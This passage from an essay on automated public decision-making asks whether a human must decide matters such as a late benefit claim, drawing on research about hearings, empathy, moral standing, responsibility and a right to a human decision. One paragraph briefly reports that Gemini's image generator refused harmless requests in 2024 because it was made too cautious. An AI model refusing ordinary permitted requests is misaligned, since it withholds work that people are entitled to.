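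She denies that this means exceptions for everyone. Many exceptions would cancel the gains from automation and make the law uncertain, and she doesn't rank empathy above efficiency. Many of her proposals apply before anyone makes a claim. She says agencies should ask whether to automate a service at all, write forms that people can follow and keep an offline alternative. In Estonia, parents of a newborn are offered the benefits they are entitled to and only have to confirm, so they have no application to send in late.

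Ranchordás would give authorities a duty to forgive people in exceptional circumstances, such as severe illness, after a decision has been made. They might excuse a missed deadline, allow more time for evidence, hold another hearing, or take on the burden of proving what an automated system has detected. The late claim fits this duty well. She cites a similar case, *Henderson v. Shinseki* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court unanimously sided with a mentally ill veteran of the Korean War who had missed a 120-day deadline by 15 days.

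Justice Alito wrote in that case that the veterans' department must help veterans develop their claims and give them the benefit of any doubt, and that a rigid deadline would conflict with that scheme. This reasoning had little to do with pity, and a judge who felt nothing for the veteran could have reached the same result by asking what the law was for. Ranchordás can accept this, because she treats empathy partly as a tool of interpretation. Her denial that she wants individualised justice is harder to sustain at the review stage. She holds that authorities can decide only case by case which circumstances are exceptional, and a reviewer who does that for every late claimant comes close to individualised justice.

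A legislature can also write forgiveness into a rule. In 2018, French legislators recognised a right to make a first mistake. Software could in principle check whether a mistake is someone's first. Such a rule for deadlines could spare people who claim late for the first time the review, as a longer time limit could. Ranchordás argues that only human decision-makers can choose to be empathic, but she admits that they can also be inflexible and unwilling to listen.

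### What people gain from a hearing

In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gave the standard account of why people want to be heard. They drew together research showing that people care about how an authority reached its decision as well as what they received, and that people who had a chance to speak tend to think the procedure fairer. Lind and Tyler thought people want to speak partly because they hope to influence the result, and partly because an authority that listens shows that it respects them as members of the group.

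Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in an experiment published in 1990. They gave students a task with a target. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and some not at all. Students who commented beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards still rated it fairer than those who could not comment.

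This is good evidence that people value a hearing for its own sake. It should also worry anyone who cares about the result, because an agency could use hearings to make people content with decisions it has already made. If the reviewer of the late claim listens warmly for twenty minutes but has no authority to accept the claim, the claimant may leave satisfied and never appeal. Ranchordás gives, as an example of empathic communication, an official letter that describes its senders as "certainly sympathetic" to someone's wish to relocate, but any mail-merge program can print the same phrase.

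A hearing can also bring out facts. MiDAS, the system Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud, produced some 34,000 false accusations. Claimants received multiple-choice questionnaires, which gave them little chance to explain what had happened. The state's auditor found that nobody had answered or returned any of the last 50,000 calls to the telephone helpline. Many people learned of the accusation only after the 30 days for an appeal had run out. Besides denying claimants the dignity of a hearing, the agency missed information that would have shown many of them to be innocent.

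Binns et al. (2018), in *'It's reducing a human being to a percentage'*, ran three experiments on how just people find algorithmic decisions, using different scenarios and styles of explanation. Participants appeared to apply much the same ideas of justice that people apply to human decision-makers. They also raised concerns about arbitrariness, generalising from other people, and dignity, as the quotation in the title suggests.

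The style of explanation mattered mainly when the same participant saw several styles. When participants saw one style repeatedly, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect of the explanation. A real claimant normally receives one letter with one explanation, so an agency may achieve very little by rewording its refusals to make them feel fairer. These experiments are also old by the standards of the technology. Participants read explanations, so the results can't show how someone would react to a system that asks about the parent and responds to the answer.

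Some later research found that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. The legal commentator David Lat mentions this difference, known as the human-AI fairness gap, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found such a gap in experiments published in 2022, and narrowed it by giving people a hearing before the AI judge. The chance to speak is apparently part of what people miss when a machine decides, and an agency could provide it without handing the decision to a human.

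### Listening without deciding

Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, proposes that courts should consider a right to human empathy but avoid a right to a human decision. Human decisions are not always empathic, and they can be very inconsistent. Among the fifteen most active judges in one American office for disability benefits, some granted fewer than 10 per cent of claims and some more than 90 per cent. If software can decide such claims more accurately and consistently, a right to a human decision would preserve the flaws of human judgement for the sake of empathy.

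Coglianese also expects automation to free officials for work that people do well. According to a report he quotes, American federal employees spend only 2 per cent of their time communicating with people outside their agencies, which is less than an hour a week. If software handled the files, an immigration officer could spend more time talking to applicants. He doubts that existing law would bring this about. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the US Supreme Court based its test for a fair procedure on the private interest at stake, the chance of reducing errors and the burden on the government. Software that makes fewer mistakes at lower cost passes easily, and the test gives almost no weight to listening.

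Under this proposal, software might decide the late claim while an official calls the claimant, hears about the parent and expresses concern. If the official can add what she hears to the file and have the software reconsider, the call serves the claimant in much the same way as a hearing. If she can't, the claimant is like the students who commented after the experimenter had fixed the target. Koulu, who thinks that in exceptional cases the reasons for a decision must reflect what the decision-maker heard, would presumably object to any arrangement in which one party listens and another decides.

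Coglianese also gives too little support for his forecast about officials' time. An agency that saves labour can use the time for conversation, but it can equally cut its budget. Ranchordás reports that the Michigan agency used MiDAS to eliminate more than 400 workers, and that calls then went unanswered. Coglianese does say that automation will make government more empathic only if officials attend enough to the need for empathy, which is why he wants courts to require human contact where the stakes are high.

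### Trading places

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue for keeping human judges because of democratic equality, a reason that would hold even if machines decided better. They expect the argument from human intuition and experience to weaken as machines improve. They think people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, so that in some meaningful sense the participants could always swap roles. A telephone call would not meet this requirement, whereas a juror who votes to convict knows that she could one day be the defendant.

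Henderson and Brennan-Marquez think that this "role-reversibility" explains some core features of the criminal jury, although it was not the historical reason for juries. Nobody can put a machine on trial, so they would not appoint robot judges until machines can also be defendants. Their later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), adds that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle.

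In the case of the late claim, much depends on what "a meaningful sense" means. The reviewer has or had parents, and grief could make her miss a deadline too. But she has a salary and knows how the benefit system works, so she may never be in this claimant's position. Citizens are more equally subject to the criminal law than to the benefit office's decisions.

Mercy fits the late claim even less well. If caring for the parent was a good cause, the claimant is entitled to have the claim accepted, and an official who accepts it as a kindness has misunderstood the rule. The official would be showing mercy only if the excuse was inadequate and she accepted the claim anyway, which a reviewer bound by "good cause" has no authority to do. A criminal court choosing a sentence has more room for mercy.

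Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that a system of AI judges might achieve those ends differently. For example, we might want judges to live under the law they apply partly because this discourages them from being cruel or careless. A machine with no career and no enemies might not need that discouragement. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that they value reversibility whatever its results, as part of what it means for equals to govern each other. Evidence about outcomes can't refute this position, but the position also gives claimants no assurance that a reversible judge will treat them better. For years, most of the Dutch judges upheld the full repayment, even though they could presumably imagine themselves as parents with a missing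 receipt.

### Seeing who is there

A judge who could change places with a claimant still has to notice that the claimant is a person with a life as full as her own. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (Van Grunsven, 2026) calls this moral perception, drawing on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. It usually takes no effort, as when a parent feels a child shivering and wraps her up without reasoning about it. People can also get better at it. For example, a parent who is not autistic may gradually learn to read an autistic child's expressions.

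Van Grunsven argues that modern law, at its best, helps people see each other in this way, and that AI threatens to disrupt this. Judges meet fewer defendants face to face. Like Solove and Matsumi, she worries about what the data leave out. Law schools may teach students to understand the software and spend less time teaching them to look closely at people. A model trained on past rulings also carries old attitudes forward, whereas human judges mature, change their minds and eventually retire.

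She admits that people see some lives less readily than others, including those of disabled people, Black people and trans people. By her own evidence, employers won 92 per cent of the court cases in the ten years after the Americans with Disabilities Act came into force. That gives little sign that face-to-face encounters were helping judges see people more clearly, though it doesn't prove that judges misperceived anyone, since some of the cases may have been weak.

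Van Grunsven replies that automation would do nothing to fix such failures. If judges have undervalued disabled people, a model that learns from their rulings will do so too, and people who campaign for recognition will have less reason to think they can change the law. The reply holds for a model that nobody corrects, but it is weaker where designers measure a bias and adjust for it. She also tentatively suggests that software could show judges where their perception is likely to fail.

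The reviewer of the late claim reads a letter but never sees the claimant's face. If moral perception needs an encounter, the agency should invite the claimant in or at least telephone. Having a human read the letter would achieve only a small part of what van Grunsven wants.

### Bloom against empathy

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argued against empathy in general because it favors some people over others. He compared empathy, meaning feeling what another person feels, to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. It tends to fall on people who are close to us or like us. He described an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which participants could move a fatally ill girl called Sheri Summers up a waiting list for treatment, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Participants whom the researchers had asked to imagine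 her feelings were much more likely to move her up. Bloom preferred compassion, a more distant concern for people's welfare, guided by reasoning.

Research on officials and judges partly supports him. Ranchordás cites Didde Cramer Jensen and Line Pedersen, who found that officials' empathy very often depends on the attitude with which citizens approach them. She also cites Adam Glynn and Maya Sen, who found that judges with daughters vote in a more feminist way on gender issues than judges with only sons. Perhaps their daughters taught these judges something true about women's lives. Even so, a woman's chances in court varied with whether her judge had daughters.

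Suppose another claimant was also five days late because a parent was dying, but wrote only that he had been looking after his dad. The first claimant wrote two moving pages, and the reviewer lost her own mother last year. She will sympathize more with the first claimant, although both have the same excuse.

Defenders of empathy can reply that Bloom's objection applies to feeling, not to understanding. Bloom largely agreed, though he pointed out that understanding other people also helps bullies and con men. Ranchordás shares some of his distrust, since she thinks emotional arguments show only one perspective and wants officials to consider several. A reviewer who understands exhaustion should serve the second claimant better, because she knows why someone in his position might write a single line.

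Another reply is that institutions shape how officials use their empathy. Jensen and Pedersen's study supports this too, finding that the effect of empathy also depends on how officials balance a client's needs against wider administrative concerns. An agency can therefore train its staff and set limits. Excluding feeling from the review altogether would help less than the agency hopes, because feeling also influences the people who write rules. Ranchordás remarks that legislation can begin as a reaction to one emotional case. A list of accepted reasons that includes a hospital stay but omits care at home may reflect which troubles the drafters found easy to imagine.

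These replies are a much stronger defence of understanding and hearing than of feeling. Feeling still has one important use, as in the example of the teacher, because it can make somebody ask a question that the file does not raise. But if the reviewer telephones only the claimants whose letters touch her, the man who wrote one line will not get a call, and he needs it more than they do. The agency could instead require a call, with the same few questions, to everyone who gives a short reason for a late claim, so that he would be heard whatever the reviewer felt about his letter.

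## Moral ability and answering for the decision

A telephone call would let the man who wrote one line be heard, but someone or something would still have to decide his claim. Many people think a person should decide it because the decision is partly moral. They may mean either of two things.

Moral competence is the ability to reach a right, or at least defensible, moral answer. A competent reviewer sees that caring for a dying parent can excuse a five-day delay in a way that simply preferring to wait can't. Moral standing means being an agent whom others can blame, who can feel the weight of what she does, and who can refuse an order she thinks is wrong. A callous reviewer has little moral competence, but people can blame her for that because she has moral standing.

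If a machine gave good answers across enough hard moral cases, it would be stubborn to deny that it had moral competence. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) describes how Susan and Michael Anderson used machine learning to infer the rules behind expert bioethicists' judgements, then programmed caregiving robots to follow those rules. Researchers now also test how language models reason about moral questions.

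Behaviour alone can't show that a system has moral standing. Susienka (2026) recounts in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that Google's Gemini image generator refused some harmless requests in 2024 because the company had made it too cautious. Nobody would credit Gemini with a conscience for this. Even a more sensible refusal with a moving explanation wouldn't settle whether anything mattered to the system. People also infer each other's standing from behaviour, so a sceptic may ask why a machine should face a harder test. One answer is that we know roughly what lies behind a colleague's apology, because she resembles us and can lose her job or lie awake worrying, whereas an engineer can train a program to produce the same apology without any of that.

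### Someone to bear the weight

Susienka, a philosopher at Sacred Heart University in Connecticut, argues from standing. She says that leaving grave decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. She has in mind judges, doctors and citizens, who already have duties to the people their decisions affect.

Her argument has three premises. The first is that everyone is entitled to "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are owed simply as human moral agents. The second is that in a grave decision, this respect requires someone to make the judgement their own and to understand what it will mean for the particular person's life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. The third is that AI can't bear this weight, and neither can an official who merely reports the AI's output. It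 follows that a defendant sentenced to life in prison by software has not received the respect he was owed, even if the sentence is correct.

Susienka also argues that handing over decisions affects the people who used to make them. A judge who has to impose a penalty herself has to keep asking whether it is proportionate. If software imposed it, fewer people would have to ask. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, Susienka fears that citizens who stop making such judgements will lose their sense of responsibility for their society.

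The second premise requires more than a human decision-maker. An official with forty files to close by evening may refuse the late claim without thinking about the claimant. Susienka, who thinks a life-changing decision about someone ought not to leave us unmoved, would criticise this official too. So a right to a human decision gives the claimant only a chance of recognition, and he may be unable to tell from the letter he receives whether anyone felt the weight of the decision before sending it.

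The third premise depends on what AI is like. Susienka accepts that many systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but she denies that they have self-consciousness or emotions, or that they share human vulnerability. She adds that even an AI that could bear the weight would lack the obligations people have to one another. This second point protects her conclusion against technical progress, but the objection would become that the decider is an outsider. That resembles Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's view that judges should be open to judgment themselves.

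Her claim that we can learn nothing about an individual from probability is a weaker part of her case. Schauer's point that knowledge of individuals also depends on generalisation applies here too. The argument from recognition does not rely on this claim.

Susienka limits her conclusion to some high-stakes decisions, probably those about liberty, health and close relationships, and wants the public to debate where the boundary lies. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge. The second concession makes sense if recognition is owed to the claimant, who can then waive it. The late claim is a borderline case because a refusal could leave the claimant unable to pay the rent, but the reviewer has never met him and has no relationship with him like that between doctor and patient.

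### Due consideration and the absent jurors

Grant and colleagues start with how people make decisions. A judge who decides on bail by flipping a coin wrongs the defendant, even if she openly admits it, because she fails to give the defendant due consideration. Giving due consideration means using a procedure that responds appropriately to the person's moral claims on how the decision is made.

They use this idea to explain what is wrong with "black box" systems, which take in many facts and can model complicated relationships between them, but whose rules nobody is in a good position to know. They argue that people have a claim that a decider should not ignore readily available evidence in their favour or rely on facts that ought not to count, and that she must take reasonable steps to respect those claims. She often can't check whether an opaque system's decisions respect them, so she has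 a reason to avoid relying on one.

In one example, a defendant has a long criminal record, but his neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his crimes and that surgeons have removed it. A risk score that leaves out this testimony still labels him dangerous. Another example is a hiring system that Amazon abandoned after finding that it marked down applications containing the word "women's". Grant and colleagues also imagine a system that treats anyone called Aloysius as extremely likely to reoffend. The name is so rare that tests of the system's general behaviour would probably never reveal the rule.

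The argument is weakest where it assumes that only machines are opaque. Grant and colleagues acknowledge psychological research suggesting that people have poor insight into how they reach their own decisions. They reply that an agency could instead use a simple statistical model whose rules anyone can inspect, and that such models often predict about as well as opaque ones. This is a good defence of their objection to black boxes, but it doesn't help defenders of human reviewers, because it favours the simple model over both black boxes and people.

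The tumour example is also partly about missing inputs. A transparent checklist with no box for medical testimony would also leave out the neurologist's testimony. A language model could process the testimony and still be opaque, so the worry there would be whether it gave the testimony proper weight.

Grant and colleagues have a separate argument that does require a human. They imagine that computer scientists can build a perfect model of any juror, which applies the same rules to the evidence and always reaches the same verdict. A court selects its jurors in the usual way, then sends them home and lets the models decide. The verdicts are as accurate as the jurors' own would have been, and the court could even publish the models' "deliberations". Grant and colleagues think this would still wrong the defendant, because no member of the political community would have taken responsibility for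 punishing him.

This argument assumes that some decisions call for a full moral agent to exercise her own moral judgement, and that software isn't such an agent. The imaginary jury supports the first assumption mainly by appealing to an intuition, which a critic can explain differently. Readers may doubt that the models are perfect, or they may disapprove of jurors who escape a civic duty. Some countries give defendants a legal right to a jury of their fellow citizens, which Grant and colleagues mention as a further reason for unease. They accept that the advantages of such models might sometimes outweigh the wrong.

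This argument allows software to advise judges. A judge who reads a recommendation and then carefully examines the defendant's circumstances can still give him full consideration, but if she accepts the recommendation without further thought, her presence makes no meaningful difference.

### A letter without a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered a letter that did not reflect a decision in anyone's mind. A taxpayer owed tax and interest. An officer entered some details into a computer template, and the system generated a letter that he did not check before it went out. The letter stated a lump sum of about A$839,000, due by a certain date, and indicated that this included the interest. The taxpayer paid, but the tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

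The Full Federal Court had to determine whether the office had decided to cancel the remaining interest. Two of the three judges held that it had not. In their view, a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter appeared to express a conclusion, but the officer had never gone through the mental process of reaching one.

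Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, since agencies now make some decisions with little or no human thought. He was also concerned that it would be unfair and create uncertainty if an agency could send someone what looked like a decision and later disown it because nobody had meant it.

The case shows that requiring a human mind can harm the person it might seem to protect. The taxpayer would have done better under a rule that bound the office to the letter it sent, whatever anyone there had been thinking. The majority's reasoning is somewhat persuasive on these facts, because the officer had made a mistake with a template and the office had not handed the decision to a machine. Some Australian statutes avoid this problem for automated decisions by treating a computer's output as the official's own decision. This makes the agency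 answer for the result, although nobody has borne any weight in Susienka's sense.

### Paying for a human decider

Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022), in *People prefer moral discretion to algorithms*, ran an experiment with university students and real money to test whether people want a human to make a moral choice about them. Pairs of "workers" spent eight minutes moving sliders to the middle of a computer screen and earned ten cents for each one. The computer then doubled one worker's earnings at random, so the pair had to share money that came partly from effort and partly from luck.

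Other participants, the "deciders", had already chosen among six rules for dividing the money, such as equal shares or payment by merit, and the computer had drawn one of their choices. Before starting work, each worker could pay ten cents to choose who would apply the drawn rule, without knowing which rule it was.

The first study let 60 workers pay for either a human, who could switch to another rule after seeing the results, or a computer, which had to apply the chosen rule. Of the workers, 55 per cent paid for the human, 18 per cent for the computer and 27 per cent chose neither. The gap of 37 percentage points between human and computer was statistically significant (*p* = 0.001).

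In the second study, the human would lose her entire €10 fee if she changed the rule. Only 14 per cent of 58 workers now paid for the human, while 19 per cent paid for the computer and 67 per cent chose neither. Jauernig and colleagues conclude that people value a human's freedom to depart from a rule more than a human's mere presence. This reading is reasonable, but only 19 workers in the second study expressed a preference, too few to rule out a modest preference for humans.

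The second result is some evidence against Susienka's view, because if people wanted someone to bear the weight of the decision, we might expect them to pay for the rule-bound human too. But her view concerns grave decisions, and dividing a few euros is a poor test of it.

The workers who wanted discretion also got little of it. Of the 20 deciders who could freely change the rule, only 4 did, and all 4 returned to the rule they had picked before seeing anyone's results. They seem to have used their discretion to restore their first choice rather than to respond to their workers.

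Workers who ended up with the free human decider correctly placed 19 sliders on average, compared with 28 for those with the computer, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations (*p* = 0.031). Jauernig and colleagues suggest that weaker workers hoped for mercy. Most of the workers compared had chosen their own decider, so the difference can't show that a human decider made anyone work less.

Other research is mixed on whether people resist algorithmic decisions. *Ruled by robots* (2024) summarises earlier findings that people are willing to give algorithms analytical tasks but resist giving them moral ones, even though they generally see algorithmic decisions as more objective. Daniel Bartels, a researcher quoted by Chicago Booth, suspects that people want to keep human discretion over right and wrong partly because they feel they "know it when they see it". *Beyond algorithm aversion*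 (2025) notes that researchers have recently disputed the idea that people are by default reluctant to use machine decisions.

Even a strong and stable preference for human deciders would not prove a moral difference between them and machines. A town might prefer judges from old local families, but that would not make those judges fairer. The preference for humans does give an agency a practical reason to offer a human decision, especially if people would otherwise distrust the result.

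### Blame without control

If standing means that others can blame the decider, an agency may want a human for a bad reason, which is to have someone else to blame. Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which Koulu uses in her criticism of oversight, compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it by taking the blame. Elish has applied the idea to automated driving.

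Something similar could happen with the late claim. Suppose the software recommends refusal and the reviewer has two minutes to confirm or change each result. If a newspaper later reports that the agency refused a grieving carer, managers can point to the reviewer's signature. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warned in a Council of Europe report that supervisors of such systems may be reluctant to intervene and may then become scapegoats for developers and organisations.

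This is an objection to token oversight, and Susienka can accept it. She wants someone to take responsibility for a decision while making it, whereas the reviewer in this example only receives the blame afterwards. The reviewer would be responsible in Susienka's sense only if the agency gave her time to read the letter, the power to accept the claim and some protection if she often disagreed with the software.

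She might also need practice in moral judgement. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) argue that institutions treat oversight too much as a procedure, although its purpose is to bring in human judgement. They propose "moral exercises", inspired by how early monastic communities reached decisions. They tried these exercises with a company, a group of academic researchers and a group of students between June and December 2024.

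Each session began with a description of an AI application suited to the group. Participants first worked alone, noting the values at stake, choosing the risk they thought most serious and writing one recommendation. They then sat in a circle and read their notes aloud without explanation, while the others wrote down what they heard as faithfully as they could. Finally, each person read out someone else's recommendation that they found especially relevant. The worksheets had room for only about 500 to 800 characters per answer, which kept talkative participants from dominating.

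These exercises could help people notice concerns they would have missed alone. The pilots were a preliminary test of whether the method was feasible and relevant in different settings, and a thoughtful discussion doesn't show that someone will later override the right decisions. The task also suits people choosing or designing software better than a reviewer with one claimant's letter. Crafa and Scantamburlo think moral exercises should become a regular practice, but if an agency trained its reviewers every month and still gave them two minutes per claim, the training would mainly make them aware of concerns they had no time to examine.

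### When nobody should have to bear it

John Danaher, a legal scholar at the University of Galway, doubts that someone should always take responsibility. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) discusses "responsibility gaps", which arise when a machine causes an outcome and no person seems properly responsible for it. Most writers want to close these gaps or deny that they exist, but Danaher thinks we should welcome some of them.

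He reports a European Commission study that separates five kinds of gap. After a harmful decision, there may be nobody to explain it, nobody to blame or nobody to pay compensation. Before the decision, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent the harm, or nobody inclined to take responsibility for it. A statute can close some of these gaps without a human decider by requiring an agency to explain its decisions and compensate people for mistakes. Blame and a sense of responsibility still need people, but those people could be the ones who chose the software.

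Danaher defends only gaps that arise from tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. For example, a doctor may be able to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, Danaher compares this to a conflict of desires. Someone who chooses a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York may still wish she had gone to New York. Similarly, the doctor's obligation to the patient she did not save stays with her as regret.

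People can cope with such choices by persuading themselves that nothing important was lost, by accepting responsibility and living with the regret, or by having someone else decide. Leaving the decision to another person may only move the burden, as when Facebook moderators look at disturbing posts so that other users don't have to. A machine can make the choice without suffering, but Danaher thinks this relieves us only if we then stop looking for a person to hold responsible.

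He says the system must be reliable and take account of the values in conflict, and people must keep making enough decisions to maintain their own moral abilities. The argument would also fail for a machine that could suffer.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that nobody loses responsibility by delegating. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget between treatments, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that deciding to delegate is a separate act, which can be blameless even if the resulting choice is terrible, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a field. He also thinks it is often unfair to blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice. This is plausible, but it applies equally when a person makes the choice. It supports treating doctors and officials more kindly but gives little reason to replace them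 with machines.

Susienka and Danaher disagree about whether the decider's distress has any value to the person affected. Susienka sees it as part of taking that person seriously, while Danaher emphasises the burden on the decider. The late claim does not normally raise this problem, because accepting a claimant with good cause takes nothing from anyone else. The problem would arise if the agency had a hardship fund for 30 people and received 50 equally strong applications. Danaher recognises that a lottery could then choose fairly without any AI, and he sees more use for machines where there are many unequal considerations to weigh. Losing applicants might still want an official to tell them the result and acknowledge what it meant for them, even if nobody had chosen between them.

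### Rules an official thinks wrong

The ability to refuse an order seems to be the clearest advantage of moral standing. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to obey it. Software can predict how a court would apply a harsh law, but that prediction does not settle whether anyone should obey the law.

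However, officials often have to apply rules they disagree with. If the scheme had no exception for good cause, the reviewer might think it cruel to refuse the carer's claim but would have no authority to accept it. Jurors have more freedom, and sometimes acquit a defendant who has plainly broken a law they consider unjust. But Grant and colleagues stress that even jurors must exercise moral judgement within their role, and a benefit reviewer's role is much narrower.

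She could still complain to her managers, warn a legislator or resign. The Dutch tax office's chief legal adviser gave such a warning in a 2017 memo. It did not stop the harm, but it left a record that someone inside the office had objected. An agency could also program software to flag harsh results, but the software would risk nothing by doing so and could not decide to bypass its managers as a matter of conscience.

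A right to disobey would protect claimants only if officials had good consciences. The reviewer who thinks the time limit is too strict would accept late claims, but a colleague who thinks the benefit is too generous could refuse valid ones just as sincerely.

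## The case against a distinctive human contribution

An agency could satisfy a law on human intervention with a reviewer who accepts late claims out of sympathy or one who refuses valid claims out of resentment. Sceptics conclude that legislators are asking for the wrong thing. Some think legislators have assumed that humans decide better, or have relied on reasons that don't support a right to a human decision. Others point out that agencies often involve a person for purposes that have little to do with judgement, and that reviewers lost much of the discretion people want to protect long ago.

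### Humans as non-machines

Ida Koivisto, a professor of public law at the University of Helsinki, thinks European technology law has brought a new kind of character into the legal system. She called these characters "new humans" in an April 2026 lecture, summarised in Universiteit Leiden's *Humans as a Legal Technology* (2026). Older laws gave powers to judges, tax inspectors and other officials with particular training and positions. The GDPR and the AI Act give tasks to a human or a "natural person", whose authority seems to come only from being human. Koivisto compares these new humans to the hero of Robert Musil's novel *The Man Without Qualities*.

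Koivisto argues that lawmakers mainly require the new human not to be a machine. If software refuses the late claim, the claimant may have a right to have a person review it. If a tired official refuses it, the claimant can appeal, but nobody has a right to avoid human decisions altogether. Koivisto infers a ranking that puts human decisions first, automated decisions with a human "in the loop" (taking part in the individual case) second, and full automation last, whatever the quality of each. She calls the assumption behind this ranking "naïve human exceptionalism". Lawmakers know that people get hungry, lose concentration and have prejudices, but when they write rules for AI, they imagine a wise overseer without these weaknesses.

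States have long tried to make their officials less human, so the assumption that officials add something distinctively human to decisions looks strange. The German sociologist Max Weber wanted civil servants to work *sine ira et studio*, without anger or passion. The American writer Lewis Mumford described the organisations that built the Egyptian pyramids as machines made of people. Legal education, standard procedures and the fear of consequences push an official towards the answer that any colleague would give.

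Koivisto proposes treating software, officials and even officials' habits of mind as "legal technologies", or ways of producing a legal result such as an administrative decision. A reviewer who has learned her agency's guidance on good cause would be one such technology. In Koivisto's view, the "pure" human, free of all technology, is a legal fiction that helps make automation acceptable.

If people define the human by contrast with the machine, they will have to change the definition as machines improve. The legal scholar Barton Beebe expects something like this. In the Weizenbaum Institute's interview *The "Death of Law"?*, he predicts a growing emphasis on the emotional, intuitive and non-rational side of legal judgement. A sceptic might say that lawyers will stress intuition because they can claim little else as distinctively human.

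Defenders can admit that legislators never argued for human superiority. Binns, Susienka and others have argued for it since, and a bad or missing justification in a statute does not refute their arguments. Weber's ideal also leaves room for judgment. An official who puts aside anger and favouritism still has to decide whether caring for a parent explains a five-day delay, and she may decide it better for having put them aside. Koivisto herself describes humans, at their best, as able to switch between mechanical work and practical wisdom, and as the best legal technology for vague situations. Defenders claim something close to this, although she presents it as an ideal that real officials often fail to meet.

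Koivisto also objects that the contrast between humans and machines puts officials and citizens on the same side, as if officials had no power over anyone. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, agrees with Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's case for judges who live under the law they apply, and adds that some of the strongest support for computational judgments of guilt comes from authoritarian legal systems. This is a serious reason to want human judges, but it doesn't answer Koivisto's objection, because an official who lives under the same laws as a claimant can still decide whether the claimant can pay his rent.

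### Testing the right to a human decision

Koivisto complains that nobody has justified the preference for humans. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, looks for a justification and does not find a general one. He first asks which decisions software could plausibly take over. He thinks they are the ones agencies make in large numbers, with enough past data for useful predictions. This excludes many matters that courts now resolve through trials, but includes welfare decisions, hiring, and predictions about defendants for bail and sentencing.

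Huq then considers four possible grounds for the right and concludes that none of them supports a general right. Human decisions might be more accurate across the whole population. People might have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and in exchanging reasons with the decider. Machine decisions might be defective in themselves, because they lack proper reasoning or attention to the individual. Machine decisions might also have bad effects on people other than those they concern.

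Two of his examples show why accuracy alone can't settle the matter. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, who was then refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result. But in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective model for predicting which water pipes were defective, under pressure from the community. The people who then chose the pipes had a far lower hit rate, so residents would have been better off if the city had kept relying on the model.

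Huq proposes "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Among defendants to whom it gives a 30 per cent chance of missing their court date, about 30 per cent should miss it. In general,

*P(Y = 1 | s = p) = p*,

where *s* is the model's score and *Y* is 1 if the event occurs. Huq wants his right to deal with unfair procedure, privacy and discrimination as well, so it must cover more than this formula.

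The proposal nevertheless fits the late claim badly, because no later event can show who had good cause. An agency could calibrate its model only against officials' past decisions. If those officials had been too harsh on carers, a perfectly calibrated model would be too harsh as well. Someone would have to judge whether the past decisions were right before using them to calibrate the model.

Defenders can also accept Huq's conclusion and make a narrower claim. Susienka wants human deciders only for some grave decisions, so her justification doesn't have to cover minor ones such as parking fines. Green, who cites both Huq and Binns with approval, accepts that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable, but thinks individual justice requires human judgement where a decision calls for ethical and contextual analysis. *AI in the Courtroom* finds a basis for human judges in the right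 to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, if that article is read in the light of human dignity. This would probably help the late claimant only if the dispute reached a tribunal.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026) is harsher about the right Europeans already have under Article 22 of the GDPR. He examines the motives for it, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He would replace the general right to a human in the loop with ways of involving people before, after and above the loop, so that they can shape and contest automated decisions. For the late claim, this might mean asking carers to comment on the form before the agency introduces it, or letting a court examine how the software treats all late claimants.

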